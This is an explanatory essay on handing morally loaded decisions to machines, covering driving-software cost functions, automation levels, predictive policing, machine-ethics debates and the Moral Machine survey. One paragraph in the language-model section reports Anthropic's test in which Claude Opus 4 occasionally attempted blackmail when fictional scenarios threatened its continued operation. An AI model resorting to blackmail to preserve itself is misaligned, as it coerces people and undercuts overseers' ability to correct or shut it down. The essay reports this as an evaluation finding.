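# Delegating moral decisions to machines: self-driving cars, predictive policing, trust and accountability

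## How a self-driving car and a crime-prediction program make decisions

A self-driving car has sensors and software that can drive it without a person at the controls. Predictive policing uses statistical models of past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved, so that police can act beforehand. The two have little in common as engineering, but writers on the ethics of machines discuss them together because both affect people who never agreed to take part. Driving software influences how much danger passengers, cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers face, and a crime-prediction program influences whom the police watch, stop and search.

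A decision is morally loaded if it distributes harm, risk, liberty or suspicion among people. Delegating a decision means handing it to a system whose output takes effect without a person making the decision for themselves. A police commander delegates the choice of where to patrol if she forwards a program's list to the next shift unread, but not if she reads the list and then makes up her own mind. Someone watching the patrols from the street could not tell which she had done.

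### One driving decision

Suppose a car is following a cyclist along a two-lane street with another car coming toward it. The software can stay behind the cyclist or pass. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides the work into five steps: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

Sensing gathers raw data. Waymo, the robotaxi company that Alphabet owns, explains what each instrument adds in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Cameras capture signs and the colours of traffic lights. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives the shape of the surroundings, and radar tracks speed, even through heavy rain or fog. Perception then turns the readings into objects with positions, such as a cyclist or a parked van. An error at this stage affects the later ones. In Kapse's example, software that misclassifies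 a traffic light can then plan a path into a collision.

The car then predicts what the cyclist will do, which may be to ride straight on or to swing out around the parked van. Conventional planners work from a single predicted future, but *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) describes a planner that draws a set of possible futures, each with a probability, and plans against all of them. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) stresses that a car makes a sequence of choices on incomplete information, so it can start to pull out and abandon the move a moment later.

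A self-driving car starts planning with a set of candidate paths. The research system in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) chooses among 64, each covering four seconds of driving with eight positions half a second apart. Some planners immediately discard the dangerous paths. The method in *Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving* (2020) checks each path at intervals such as a tenth of a second and discards it if the car's position would overlap an obstacle's predicted position at the same moment.

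A cost function ranks what is left. It is a formula that turns a path into one number, higher for worse paths, and the software takes the cheapest. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018), on the Chinese company Baidu's driving software, adds up a cost for lack of smoothness, a cost for closeness to obstacles and a cost for straying from the lane. Many newer planners reverse the sign and take the highest score, which comes to the same thing. *SWIFT* (2026), another research system, uses this formula:

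score = N × D × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

Each letter stands for a value between 0 and 1 that a neural network estimates for the path. N is high if the car causes no collision, D if it stays on drivable ground, T if it keeps a good margin of time before any collision, P if it makes progress and C if the ride is comfortable. Here are three paths past the cyclist, with invented values:

| Path | N | D | T | P | C | Score |
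|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Pass now, through a narrow gap | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Pass by mounting the pavement | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Because N and D multiply everything else, no amount of progress can make the car choose the path over the pavement. The other terms can offset one another, and here the car passes the cyclist. If the designers had given the time margin twice the weight, staying behind the cyclist would have won by 0.77 to 0.70. The designers made another, less obvious choice when they defined N to cover only collisions for which the car would be at fault.

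Control, the last step, turns the winning path into steering and braking, and then the cycle starts again.

Some cars combine these steps. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said in the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that Tesla had moved to one large neural network, which takes in camera video and outputs the next action. Engineers call this end-to-end driving. His main reason was that "codifying human values is really difficult". He showed a car using the empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, and said he would not know how to write down how to weigh the discomfort of the puddle against the risk of using that lane. Tesla's network learns this trade-off from human driving.

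Waymo also trains its network as a whole, but adds a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. A Waymo vice president told Axios that purely end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety standard (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios pointed out that such a standard also favours the company with the longest head start. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests that both sides exaggerate the difference. According to *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the strongest end-to-end planners in research still generate candidate paths, score each one and output the best.

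### Levels of automation

How much of this work a car does alone depends on which feature is switched on. SAE International's engineering standard, *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The disputes mostly concern levels 2, 3 and 4.

At level 2, partial driving automation, the software steers and controls speed while a person watches the road and remains the driver. People often call such features driver assistance, though in the standard that name refers to level 1. Almost all assisted-driving systems on the market are level 2, including Tesla's Full Self-Driving, according to the Reuters report *Carmakers advance 'eyes-off' driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (TimesLIVE, 2026).

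At level 3, conditional automation, the system does all the driving under set conditions. The person may look away from the road but must take over when the car signals. This handover is the main weakness, because the person needs time to return to driving. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Reuters that the car has to keep driving for at least six seconds, "probably much more", in the meantime.

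A level 4 car works only in certain places and conditions, but nobody has to take over. If something goes wrong, the car must reach a safe stop by itself. Waymo's robotaxis are level 4. A level 5 car would not have those restrictions. The term "automated driving system" covers levels 3 to 5.

Carmakers disagree about whether level 3 is worth selling. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its level 3 system from the new 7 Series, and S&P expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with its flagship models. High cost, weak demand and the manufacturer's liability, which starts at level 3, make these systems less attractive to sell. Volkswagen, however, has begun level 3 tests in the Chinese city of Hefei and hopes to deliver cars in 2027, according to Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026).

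The SAE levels describe the role a design gives the person, regardless of what the person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road is still the driver under the standard. So level 2 involves no delegation by definition, though there may be a good deal of it in practice.

### One policing decision

The term "predictive policing" came into wide use in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, worked with federal officials on forecasting crime from data. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, traces the history from there. In 2011 the National Institute of Justice backed trials in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, which the RAND Corporation evaluated. Two kinds of program emerged. Place-based systems forecast where crime is likely to happen, and person-based systems forecast who is likely to commit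 a crime or be a victim of one.

A place-based decision starts when somebody reports a burglary and an officer records the type of offence, the address and the time. The program sorts thousands of such records into cells on a map, calculates a number for each cell and ranks the cells by that number. A commander with a dozen patrol cars then sends them to the highest-ranked cells.

*Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations*, from Britain's Home Office, describes a map given to police forces in 2026 that locates knife crime to within 0.1 square kilometres. A city of 100 square kilometres has a thousand cells of that size. The worst cells get extra patrols, cameras, live facial recognition and knife arches, which are walk-through metal detectors. The map mainly shows where knife crime already clusters. In Sarasota, Florida, the police and the University of South Florida began testing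 a forecasting system in February 2026 to predict crime patterns and place patrols accordingly, the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал reports in *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*.

A person-based system produces a list of people. Avon and Somerset Police, in south-west England, built an app for managing known offenders. The German-language article *Predictive Policing* summarises a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and WIRED, which counted the app among at least 23 predictive models. Others estimated who might miss a court date, go missing or suffer domestic abuse, so a high score could in principle lead to help as well as scrutiny. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quotes a 404 Media report that US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

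A person-based score casts suspicion on one individual, while a high-ranking map cell casts it on everyone who lives in or walks through the area, including people on its quiet streets. In *Crime mapping in the AI era*, Sampson, the former UK surveillance camera commissioner, objects to broad-area crime maps because they imply that risk is even across an area when it may differ sharply from one block to the next.

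### When someone makes the moral choice

Neither system's code has to mention right and wrong. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) calls a system an "implicit moral machine" if its program contains no moral rules but its mistakes can hurt people. Moral content enters the two systems at different times.

Designers make many of these choices before the system is used. In *A Unified Candidate Set with Scene-Adaptive Refinement via Diffusion* (2026), they fix the weights on safety, progress and comfort before the car meets any road user. FrenetiX, an open-source planner described in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026), minimises whatever cost function its user supplies. The designers of a crime-prediction program decide which offences count, how many years of records to use, how large each map cell is and how long the list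 is. A driver in an emergency acts on reflex, but designers "do have the time to get it right", as the philosopher Patrick Lin writes in a passage that Roff quotes. Lin concludes that designers bear more responsibility for bad outcomes.

Roff agrees that the engineers' objectives deserve questioning, but doubts that any engineer could plan the right action for each situation in advance. The software must therefore decide some things while driving, by applying general priorities to streets its designers never saw. Systems that learn from data leave more of these decisions to the software. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports a post in which Elluswamy wrote that cars trained on human driving "learn values that are aligned with what humans value". Human drivers also speed and tailgate, so the designers of such a car make their moral choice largely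 by deciding whose driving it should copy.

A police commander can ignore the program's list, and the officer who arrives in a listed grid cell still decides whom to stop. A passenger in a level 4 car has no comparable chance to change the car's decision.

### The two cases side by side

| | Driverless car (level 4) | Crime-prediction program |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each decision | Fractions of a second | Usually hours or days |
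| Person between output and action | None | Commander, officer or both |
| Visibility of errors | High for crashes | Low |
| Usual operator | A company | The state |

Only the crime-prediction program has a person between its output and the resulting action, largely because of speed. When something appears from behind a parked car, "milliseconds really matter", Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI. No supervisor could approve each path in that time. A patrol plan can wait for a second opinion, so it is hard to excuse a police force that never seeks one. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that fully autonomous driving may be almost unique in letting machines make dangerous decisions without human supervision.

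The two systems differ even more in how easily their errors can be measured. A crash leaves damage and usually a report, and crashes can be counted per mile driven. Waymo (2026) could therefore report that, over more than 220 million driverless miles, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault. Police forecasts have no comparable record of errors. If officers patrol a high-ranking cell and no burglary follows, the forecast may have been wrong, or the patrol may have scared the burglar off. Someone whom police stop for no good reason may never learn that a program contributed to the stop. In Avon and Somerset, even the independent auditors could not find the source code or the list of variables the models used.

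People can demand different things depending on who operates the system. A customer who distrusts a robotaxi can take another cab, though a cyclist beside it has no such option. Nobody can choose a different police force, and the police, unlike a taxi company, can detain people.

Both cases raise questions about trust and accountability. Trust concerns when it is reasonable to accept a system's output, and what evidence a passenger, a cyclist or a resident would need first. (Philosophers separate trust from mere reliance, as discussed later.) If the car hits someone, or officers go to the wrong door because of the program's list, the question of accountability is who has to explain what happened, and who pays for the harm or is punished.

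## Whether a machine can make a moral decision

When driving software passes a cyclist, it picks the path with the best score. Philosophers disagree about whether this could ever count as a moral decision. They also disagree about how much the question matters, since the cyclist gets the same clearance either way.

Machine ethics studies how to build machines that take moral considerations into account, and whether anyone should. Much of the argument is about moral agents, beings that can recognise moral reasons, act on them and answer for what they do. Adult humans are moral agents, and hardly anyone claims that a robotaxi or a crime map is one. The dispute is over how close a machine has to come to being a moral agent before people may let it make a moral decision.

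### Four kinds of ethical machine

Much of the field has adopted the philosopher James Moor's classification of ethical agents. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) starts with ethical impact agents, machines that help or harm people whether or not anyone intended it, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Examples are a cash machine that pays out the right amount and a plane that warns its pilot when the ground is near.

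An explicit ethical agent can pick out the ethically important facts in various situations, work out what to do and settle conflicts between principles. A full ethical agent can do this too, and has consciousness, intentionality (its thoughts are about things) and free will. Moor's main example of a full ethical agent is a normal adult.

The terms are easy to mix up. Bonnefon and colleagues use "implicit moral machine" to mean a machine that contains no moral rules but can hurt people by mistake. This is closer to Moor's ethical impact agent than to his implicit ethical agent.

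A crime map is an ethical impact agent because it affects whom the police watch, whatever its designers intended. A level 4 car is at least an implicit ethical agent, since its designers made collisions count heavily against a path. Its scoring formula trades safety against progress, as an explicit ethical agent might, but contains only estimates of things like collisions and seconds of margin. The formula doesn't represent a cyclist's claim not to be endangered, so the software cannot detect when its weights have produced a morally unacceptable answer. Moor allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may be a matter of degree, and such a car is near the implicit end.

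Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents, because he thought full agents too ambitious and implicit ones too modest. But he held that a machine's competence does not settle whether people should use it. A robot might be good at choosing someone's dinner, but she could still reasonably want to choose it herself. By the same reasoning, a resident could accept that a program ranks streets accurately and still want a person to decide whom the police stop. But people ran the relief effort after Hurricane Katrina so badly that Moor could imagine a robot distributing aid more fairly.

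### Rules, examples and mixtures

In their book *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen sort attempts to build ethical machines into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. In *Thinking about ‘ethics’ in the ethics of AI* (2020), Wong and Simon summarise these approaches and explain why they doubt all three.

In a top-down design, engineers choose an ethical theory or a set of principles and program the machine to follow it. They then have to defend their choice, and every ethical theory is disputed. Following a principle literally also causes problems. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots a law against injuring a human being or, through inaction, allowing one to come to harm. Moor points out that a robot bound by this law might have to go out and protect strangers. A robotaxi that followed it could abandon its passenger's route to block a drunk driver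 two streets away.

A bottom-up machine learns from examples what people treat as right and wrong. Suppose a police program learns from ten years of records showing whom officers thought worth stopping. It will learn the officers' bad judgements along with the good ones, because the records don't distinguish between them. Wong and Simon argue more generally that popularity does not justify a view, and they criticise the Moral Machine, an online survey about unavoidable crashes, on the same grounds.

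Hybrid designs combine written rules with a trained network. Waymo's car is roughly a hybrid, because a separate layer checks the paths that its trained network proposes. These designs have a problem when the two parts disagree. For example, if an ambulance comes up behind a car at a red light, the network might propose edging over the stop line to make room, as it learned from human drivers, while the checking layer rejects the move as illegal. Engineers could write an exception for ambulances, but they would again have to foresee cases one at a time. If they let the network overrule the checks instead, the checks would no longer protect people from the network's mistakes.

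However it is designed, a machine has to tell which facts matter morally. A ball rolling into the road matters because a child may follow it, but its colour is irrelevant. Wong and Simon's deeper objection is that machine ethics focuses too narrowly on the moment of choice. They imagine an app through which residents report damaged roads, and an algorithm that ranks the repairs. If fewer people in poor districts have smartphones, the algorithm will favour richer districts even if its code is impartial. Improving the program's moral reasoning would not help much, because the unfairness comes from the reports. Crime maps also depend on who reports crimes and which crimes they report.

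### The case against building moral machines

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, doubt that anyone should be trying. By an artificial moral agent they mean a robot that reasons about moral questions, beyond mere safety, without a person guiding it at the time. They go through the reasons that machine ethicists have given for building one and reject them all.

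One reason given for building moral machines is that robots will inevitably work in hospitals, in armies and on roads, so they will need morals. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in a morally charged setting without having a moral role there. Nobody expects a therapy dog in a care home to reason about ethics. They also describe Corti, software that checks emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and passes its findings to the operator, who decides what to do. A crime map has the same limited role if the commander who reads it decides for herself.

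Another reason given for building moral reasoning into robots is that it would stop them from hurting people. But blade guards were enough to make lawnmowers safe, and door sensors were enough for lifts. Some machine ethicists answer that robots are becoming too complex for such fixes, since engineers can no longer predict what they will do. In that case, van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict where the robots work. AlphaGo can surprise its designers, but this harms nobody because it only plays Go. The two also find it odd to call a machine unpredictable while promising that its morals will win the public's trust.

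Their best example against machines that refuse improper orders is a car fitted with a breathalyser. A couple have been drinking at home and the man becomes violent. The woman runs to her car, but the breathalyser detects alcohol and the engine will not start. The device is enforcing a sensible rule, but in this case she may die as a result.

The hope that machines will reason better than people presupposes a moral standard by which to compare them. Even if such a standard existed, people who hand over their moral reasoning might lose the skill. Some machine ethicists also hope to learn about human morality by programming it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are doubtful, because people's actual judgements depend heavily on emotion and circumstance, which ethical theories mostly leave out. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

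The comparison with lawnmowers is limited because a blade guard protects everyone at once, while a car that gives a cyclist more room moves closer to the oncoming traffic. Its designers therefore have to weigh one person's safety against another's when they set the safety margins. This is an ethical decision, but it doesn't prove that the car needs moral reasoning of its own, since the designers could do the reasoning beforehand. Restricting where the car can drive also helps only up to a point, because even a level 4 car's permitted area can include city streets, which are much less predictable than a Go board.

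Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an artificial moral agent. In a joint response by machine ethicists, Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019) include machines that are merely designed to avoid unethical consequences. A car that penalises collisions already qualifies under this definition but not under van Wynsberghe and Robbins's, and their moratorium would not cover it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins do have a reason to care about the term, because customers may come to believe that a robot cares about them if a company calls it moral.

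### Whether moral judgement comes down to rules

A more ambitious objection tries to show that no machine could make moral decisions properly, however good the engineering. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser put forward two arguments of this kind in 2015. They were writing about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. The blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets out the argument about rules as follows:

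1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that a complete list of principles could capture it.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and his co-authors rely for the second premise on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that human moral judgement works from general principles at all.

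This premise applies easily to driving and policing. McDowell could have used the breathalyser case. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, adds that drivers break the rules all the time, and asks whether a car could judge when exceeding the speed limit by 10% is appropriate. In the United States, an officer needs "reasonable suspicion" to stop someone. That depends on all the circumstances, and a checklist for it would eventually pick out someone no sensible officer would suspect.

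The first premise is the weak one because, as *Should we stop killer robots* points out, a learning system can infer its own principles from large numbers of sample cases without anyone writing them down. This was mostly a future possibility in 2015, but cars such as Tesla's now work this way.

McDowell's point was about codes that people can draw up and apply. A vast table of numerical weights is not a code in that sense, so the premise cannot be defended by saying that a trained network is still a computation, and therefore a rule of a sort. The drawback of learning is that if engineers cannot state what a network has learned, they cannot read through it for bad rules before the car is in an unusual situation. They have to rely on tests, which may miss some of those rules.

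Moor had already given a different answer to the argument. He reasoned that even if no algorithm gives the right moral answer in every situation, people manage without one, so they must have some other procedure. He saw no reason why a robot could not have a similar procedure, and said the robot could be competent without being perfect.

As a fallback, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that judgement may require consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and intuitions until they fit together, all of which they believe are beyond any computer. *Should we stop killer robots* treats such claims with caution because past claims about what computers can never do have tended to turn out false. The argument does succeed against a hand-written rulebook, but this is a much narrower result than its conclusion about all computers.

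### Whether the right reasons matter

The other argument grants, for the sake of discussion, that machines might decide as well as people do. It runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone who decides a matter of life and death ought to act for the right moral reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one must take some fact to count for or against what one does.
3. A machine cannot take facts in this way, however good its output.
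4. Therefore there is a moral objection to letting machines make such decisions.

Purves and his co-authors think the objection always applies but that large enough benefits can outweigh it, so they do not call for an absolute ban.

They support this mainly with a story, which Dombrovszki quotes in full. A sociopath joins an army that is fighting a just war. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never sees hurting them as a reason not to do something. He follows orders, spares civilians, uses no more force than the rules of war allow and kills many enemy soldiers. They argue that anyone troubled by sending him into battle should be equally troubled by sending a machine.

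The paper accepts an odd consequence of its argument. A "smart" landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that an ordinary mine, which kills whoever steps on it, does not, because only the smart mine chooses its victims, and it does so without the right reasons. The paper adds that sparing civilians would be a moral improvement to weigh against this objection.

Critics tend to look at the results. *Should we stop killer robots* gives the example of a human soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. Over a thousand decisions, the soldier would pick 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. The 150 additional people wrongly targeted by the soldier would probably not choose to face him on account of his moral judgement.

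*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill* (2022) adds that real soldiers do not always act for good reasons. A machine at least cannot act for bad ones, so preferring human troops on this ground makes sense only if the troops are ideal. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both the argument about rules and the argument about reasons. Purves and Jenkins themselves later acknowledged part of the difficulty. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, they and Skerker write that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a person kills a combatant.

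Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hoped that their argument would not apply to driverless cars. They said that cars have a peaceful purpose and rarely make lethal decisions. Dombrovszki finds neither difference convincing. Relying on rarity requires a limit on how many lethal decisions are acceptable, and if a good purpose is enough, it could also excuse a weapon when the commanders who deploy it have the right intentions. The appeal to rarity is also weak because a car that seldom chooses between deaths still shifts danger from one person to another on almost every street.

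A simpler reason the argument fails for cars is that its first premise is implausible for driving. Many people brake at a crossing out of habit or fear of losing their licence. A pedestrian who gets across safely has no complaint against them, so it is hard to see why she would have one against a car that braked for no reason of its own.

Policing is different. Suppose two officers each stop a driver for a broken tail light, one for road safety and the other because the driver is black. The stops could look identical on video, but most people would still say the second officer wronged the driver. Purves and his co-authors remark that an officer's intentions matter even when she is carrying out official duties, and here they seem right.

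A program that learns from the second officer's records can go on picking out the drivers he would have picked, even though it cannot hate anyone, so it is not necessarily an improvement. If an officer stops a man only because his name is on a list, she has no reason of her own to suspect him. She can fix this by finding out why he is listed and judging whether that justifies a stop. If she doesn't, the right-reasons objection applies to her, and she has no excuse, because she could have looked for a reason.

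### Agency without duties

The philosopher Linda Eggert (2023) considers the rights of the person harmed. One person's rights usually come with duties for others. A pedestrian has a right not to be run over, so other people have a duty not to run her over, and anyone who breaches that duty violates her right. A self-driving car acts fairly independently but cannot understand a duty, so it seems to have none. Eggert calls this combination "Agency Without Duties". If such a car hits a pedestrian, and nobody can trace the harm to a designer or operator who did something wrong, it is hard to say that anyone violated her right.

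Eggert considers three responses and finds them all unsatisfying. The "bad luck" approach treats the crash as harm without a wrong, like a lightning strike. That would weaken the pedestrian's claim to compensation. Eggert also thinks it misdescribes the crash, which no reckless driver caused but which also differs from being hit by a runaway trolley that the wind set rolling.

The "Thomsonian" approach takes its name from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. On this view, the pedestrian would keep her full claim to compensation. Jeff McMahan objected that moral constraints cannot apply to a falling boulder or a charging tiger, so neither can violate anyone's rights. Eggert suspects that the approach would need a new category of agent, one that can breach duties but cannot meaningfully fulfil them.

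The "moral room" approach is to design machines that behave as if they had duties. The name comes from John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but gives fitting Chinese answers by following a rulebook. In the moral room, the rulebook supplies moral answers. Eggert replies that complying with a duty involves knowing that one has it and rejecting the alternatives because of it.

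The person in the room lacks what Eggert calls moral receptiveness, which has three components:

- the capacity to perceive that some features of a situation are moral ones;
- the capacity to reason about how those features interact, to weigh them and justify the result, even in situations unlike any met before;
- the desire to get the decision right, with scruples about getting it wrong.

The last component rests on her view that some decisions ought to be difficult. For example, a commander considering a wave of searches on a housing estate after a stabbing should feel the pull of both the residents' safety and the liberty of the young men her officers will search. A program has no such difficulty when it ranks one estate first and another last.

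Eggert does not claim that every decision needs a receptive decision-maker. The need may be decisive in criminal sentencing but is irrelevant to sorting recycling, and she leaves open where the line falls between them. Deciding whom to stop and search looks closer to sentencing, because it involves a judgement about a particular person and there is usually time to make it carefully. Driving is harder to place, because a crash can kill someone but even a human driver has no time for scruples in an emergency. Receptiveness is more useful earlier, when designers choose what the car should take into account.

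### What language models add

In 2007 Moor called explicit ethical agents futuristic. Language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate their own, appear to have changed that. Given a situation described in ordinary words, they can pick out what matters morally and produce an argument for a course of action.

People often like the moral advice that machines give. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate advice from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The raters found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

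Moor had proposed a similar test. He thought the most convincing evidence of a robot's ethical competence would be that it could justify its decisions as persuasively as a good human decision-maker. By that measure GPT-4o did well. But the study measured people's opinions of the advice, and Wong and Simon's objection to bottom-up machines, that an answer most people like can still be wrong, applies here too. Readers may also favor fluent and tactful answers, which language models are good at producing.

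Giving advice is also only a small part of acting well. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser distinguish three mistakes that an autonomous system can make: getting the facts wrong, judging them badly, and carrying out a sound decision at the wrong moment or in the wrong way. Someone who writes to an advice column has already noticed the problem and left out most of what doesn't matter, and the columnist has days to reply. Comparing answers to such letters therefore mainly tests judgment. A car whose software could write a good essay on the rights of cyclists might still mistake a cyclist for a signpost or brake half a second late. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes did not depend on its cars being able to discuss ethics.

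A system may also fail to follow its own good advice. In 2025 Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 in fictional scenarios that threatened the model's continued operation. The model occasionally attempted blackmail, which Anthropic described as rare and difficult to elicit. The same model could easily have explained why blackmail is wrong. Evaluators therefore need to observe how a system acts under the pressures it will meet in use.

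Language models fit police work better than driving because many police decisions start from written records and can wait an hour. A commander could ask a model why a street is at the top of the list and get a clear, reasonable answer. But if a separate program ranked the streets, that answer may be only a plausible account of why someone might rank the street first. She would need to know which records and variables actually moved it up the list, and a well-written answer could make her less likely to ask.

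## Crashes in which someone must be harmed

Sometimes every path open to a driverless car ends in a collision, and the software still has to choose a path. Writers on machine ethics usually analyze these crashes using the trolley problem, a thought experiment the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967.

In the usual version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can pull a lever and send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge in front of it. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, cites a study in which about 90% of people approved of pulling the lever and only about 10% approved of pushing the man, although either act kills one person to save five. Philosophers have tried for decades to explain the difference. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the bystander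 version famous, eventually concluded that the bystander should not pull the lever.

### From trolleys to cars

Goodall (2014) argues in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that even a very good self-driving car could face such a choice. If a car is waiting at a red light, hemmed in by other cars, and a distracted truck driver comes up behind it, perfect sensors and instant reactions would not get the car out of the way.

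In Goodall's main example, a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past. Squeezing past works only if the bus swings back in time, which is unlikely, and otherwise leads to a worse crash than the head-on one. Goodall's simplest formula for comparing the options multiplies the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

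f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x | X)

X is the path, x is one possible outcome of that path, s is the severity of that outcome and P is its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that driving off the bridge has a severity of 9, the head-on crash has a severity of 6, and squeezing past has a severity of 0 if the bus swings back and 9 if it doesn't. If the bus has a 10% chance of swinging back, squeezing past has an expected severity of 8.1 and the car should take the head-on crash. If the chance is 40%, the expected severity of squeezing past falls to 5.4 and it becomes the best option.

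Goodall considers the probabilities harder to handle technically, but the severities harder morally because someone has to put deaths, injuries and damaged property on a single scale. The scale must also account for whether a bus is empty or full of children. A single number also doesn't show who gets hurt, such as when driving off the bridge would harm only the people in the car.

Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, describes a car that will kill an eight-year-old girl if it swerves one way, an 80-year-old grandmother if it swerves the other, and both if it goes straight on. Many people would spare the girl because she has most of her life ahead of her. But the code of ethics of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers commits its members not to discriminate by age. Killing both seems worse than killing one, and choosing at random ignores what may be good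 reasons for sparing one of them.

Lin also describes a car that is about to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises harm will hit him. This would penalise him for being careful, and other riders might stop wearing helmets. Lin compares such programming to a targeting algorithm.

In a third case, a school bus with 28 children comes round a bend on a cliff road, partly in the car's lane. Counting the bus driver and the car's one occupant, 30 people are at risk. If each has a one in three chance of dying in the collision, braking leads to ten expected deaths. Driving off the cliff is certain to kill the car's occupant but no one else, so a car that minimises expected deaths would do that.

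### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), put such choices to the public through a website that opened in 2016. Players saw a driverless car that could not avoid killing someone and chose whether it stayed on course or swerved. Each option killed a different group of one to five characters, and the site had no button for "no preference".

The scenarios varied nine factors: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, high or low social status, passengers or pedestrians, people crossing legally or jaywalkers, and staying on course or swerving. Each session had 13 scenarios, nearly all drawn from about 26 million possible ones. Because several factors changed at once, the researchers used a statistical method called conjoint analysis to estimate how much each one affected people's choices on average.

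"The Moral Machine experiment" collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When a scenario set young characters against old ones, players spared the young about three times in four, a difference in probability of 0.49. They also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, though less strongly. In comparisons of single characters, players were less likely to spare criminals than dogs.

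The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by their pattern of preferences, which produced three clusters:

| Cluster | Countries | Distinctive preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Nearer the middle on age and status |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and others | Much weaker preference for the young and for high status |
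| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, women and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

Some differences correlated with social conditions. People in countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, and people in more unequal countries were more willing to save a rich character over a poor one.

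Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the players, who had chosen to visit the site, were not representative of their countries. They also acknowledge that the scenarios were unrealistic in that players knew for certain who everyone was and who would die.

### An option to treat people equally

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray thought the forced choice had created some of these preferences. If the only options are killing men and killing women, someone who wants the car to ignore sex cannot say so. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), they surveyed about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain on how cars should be programmed. Some had to choose between two groups, while others could also choose to treat both equally.

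When forced to choose, participants answered much as people had in the Moral Machine. For example, 87.7% chose to save women over men. But among people who also had the option of equal treatment, 97.9% wanted the car to treat men and women equally. With that option, the preference for high-status people fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, according to Hölzer. In another of Bigman and Gray's studies, 89.9% of participants preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people in danger, to one that also considered age, sex and status. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if people in the Moral Machine had been forced to choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but hardly anyone would conclude that people want racist cars.

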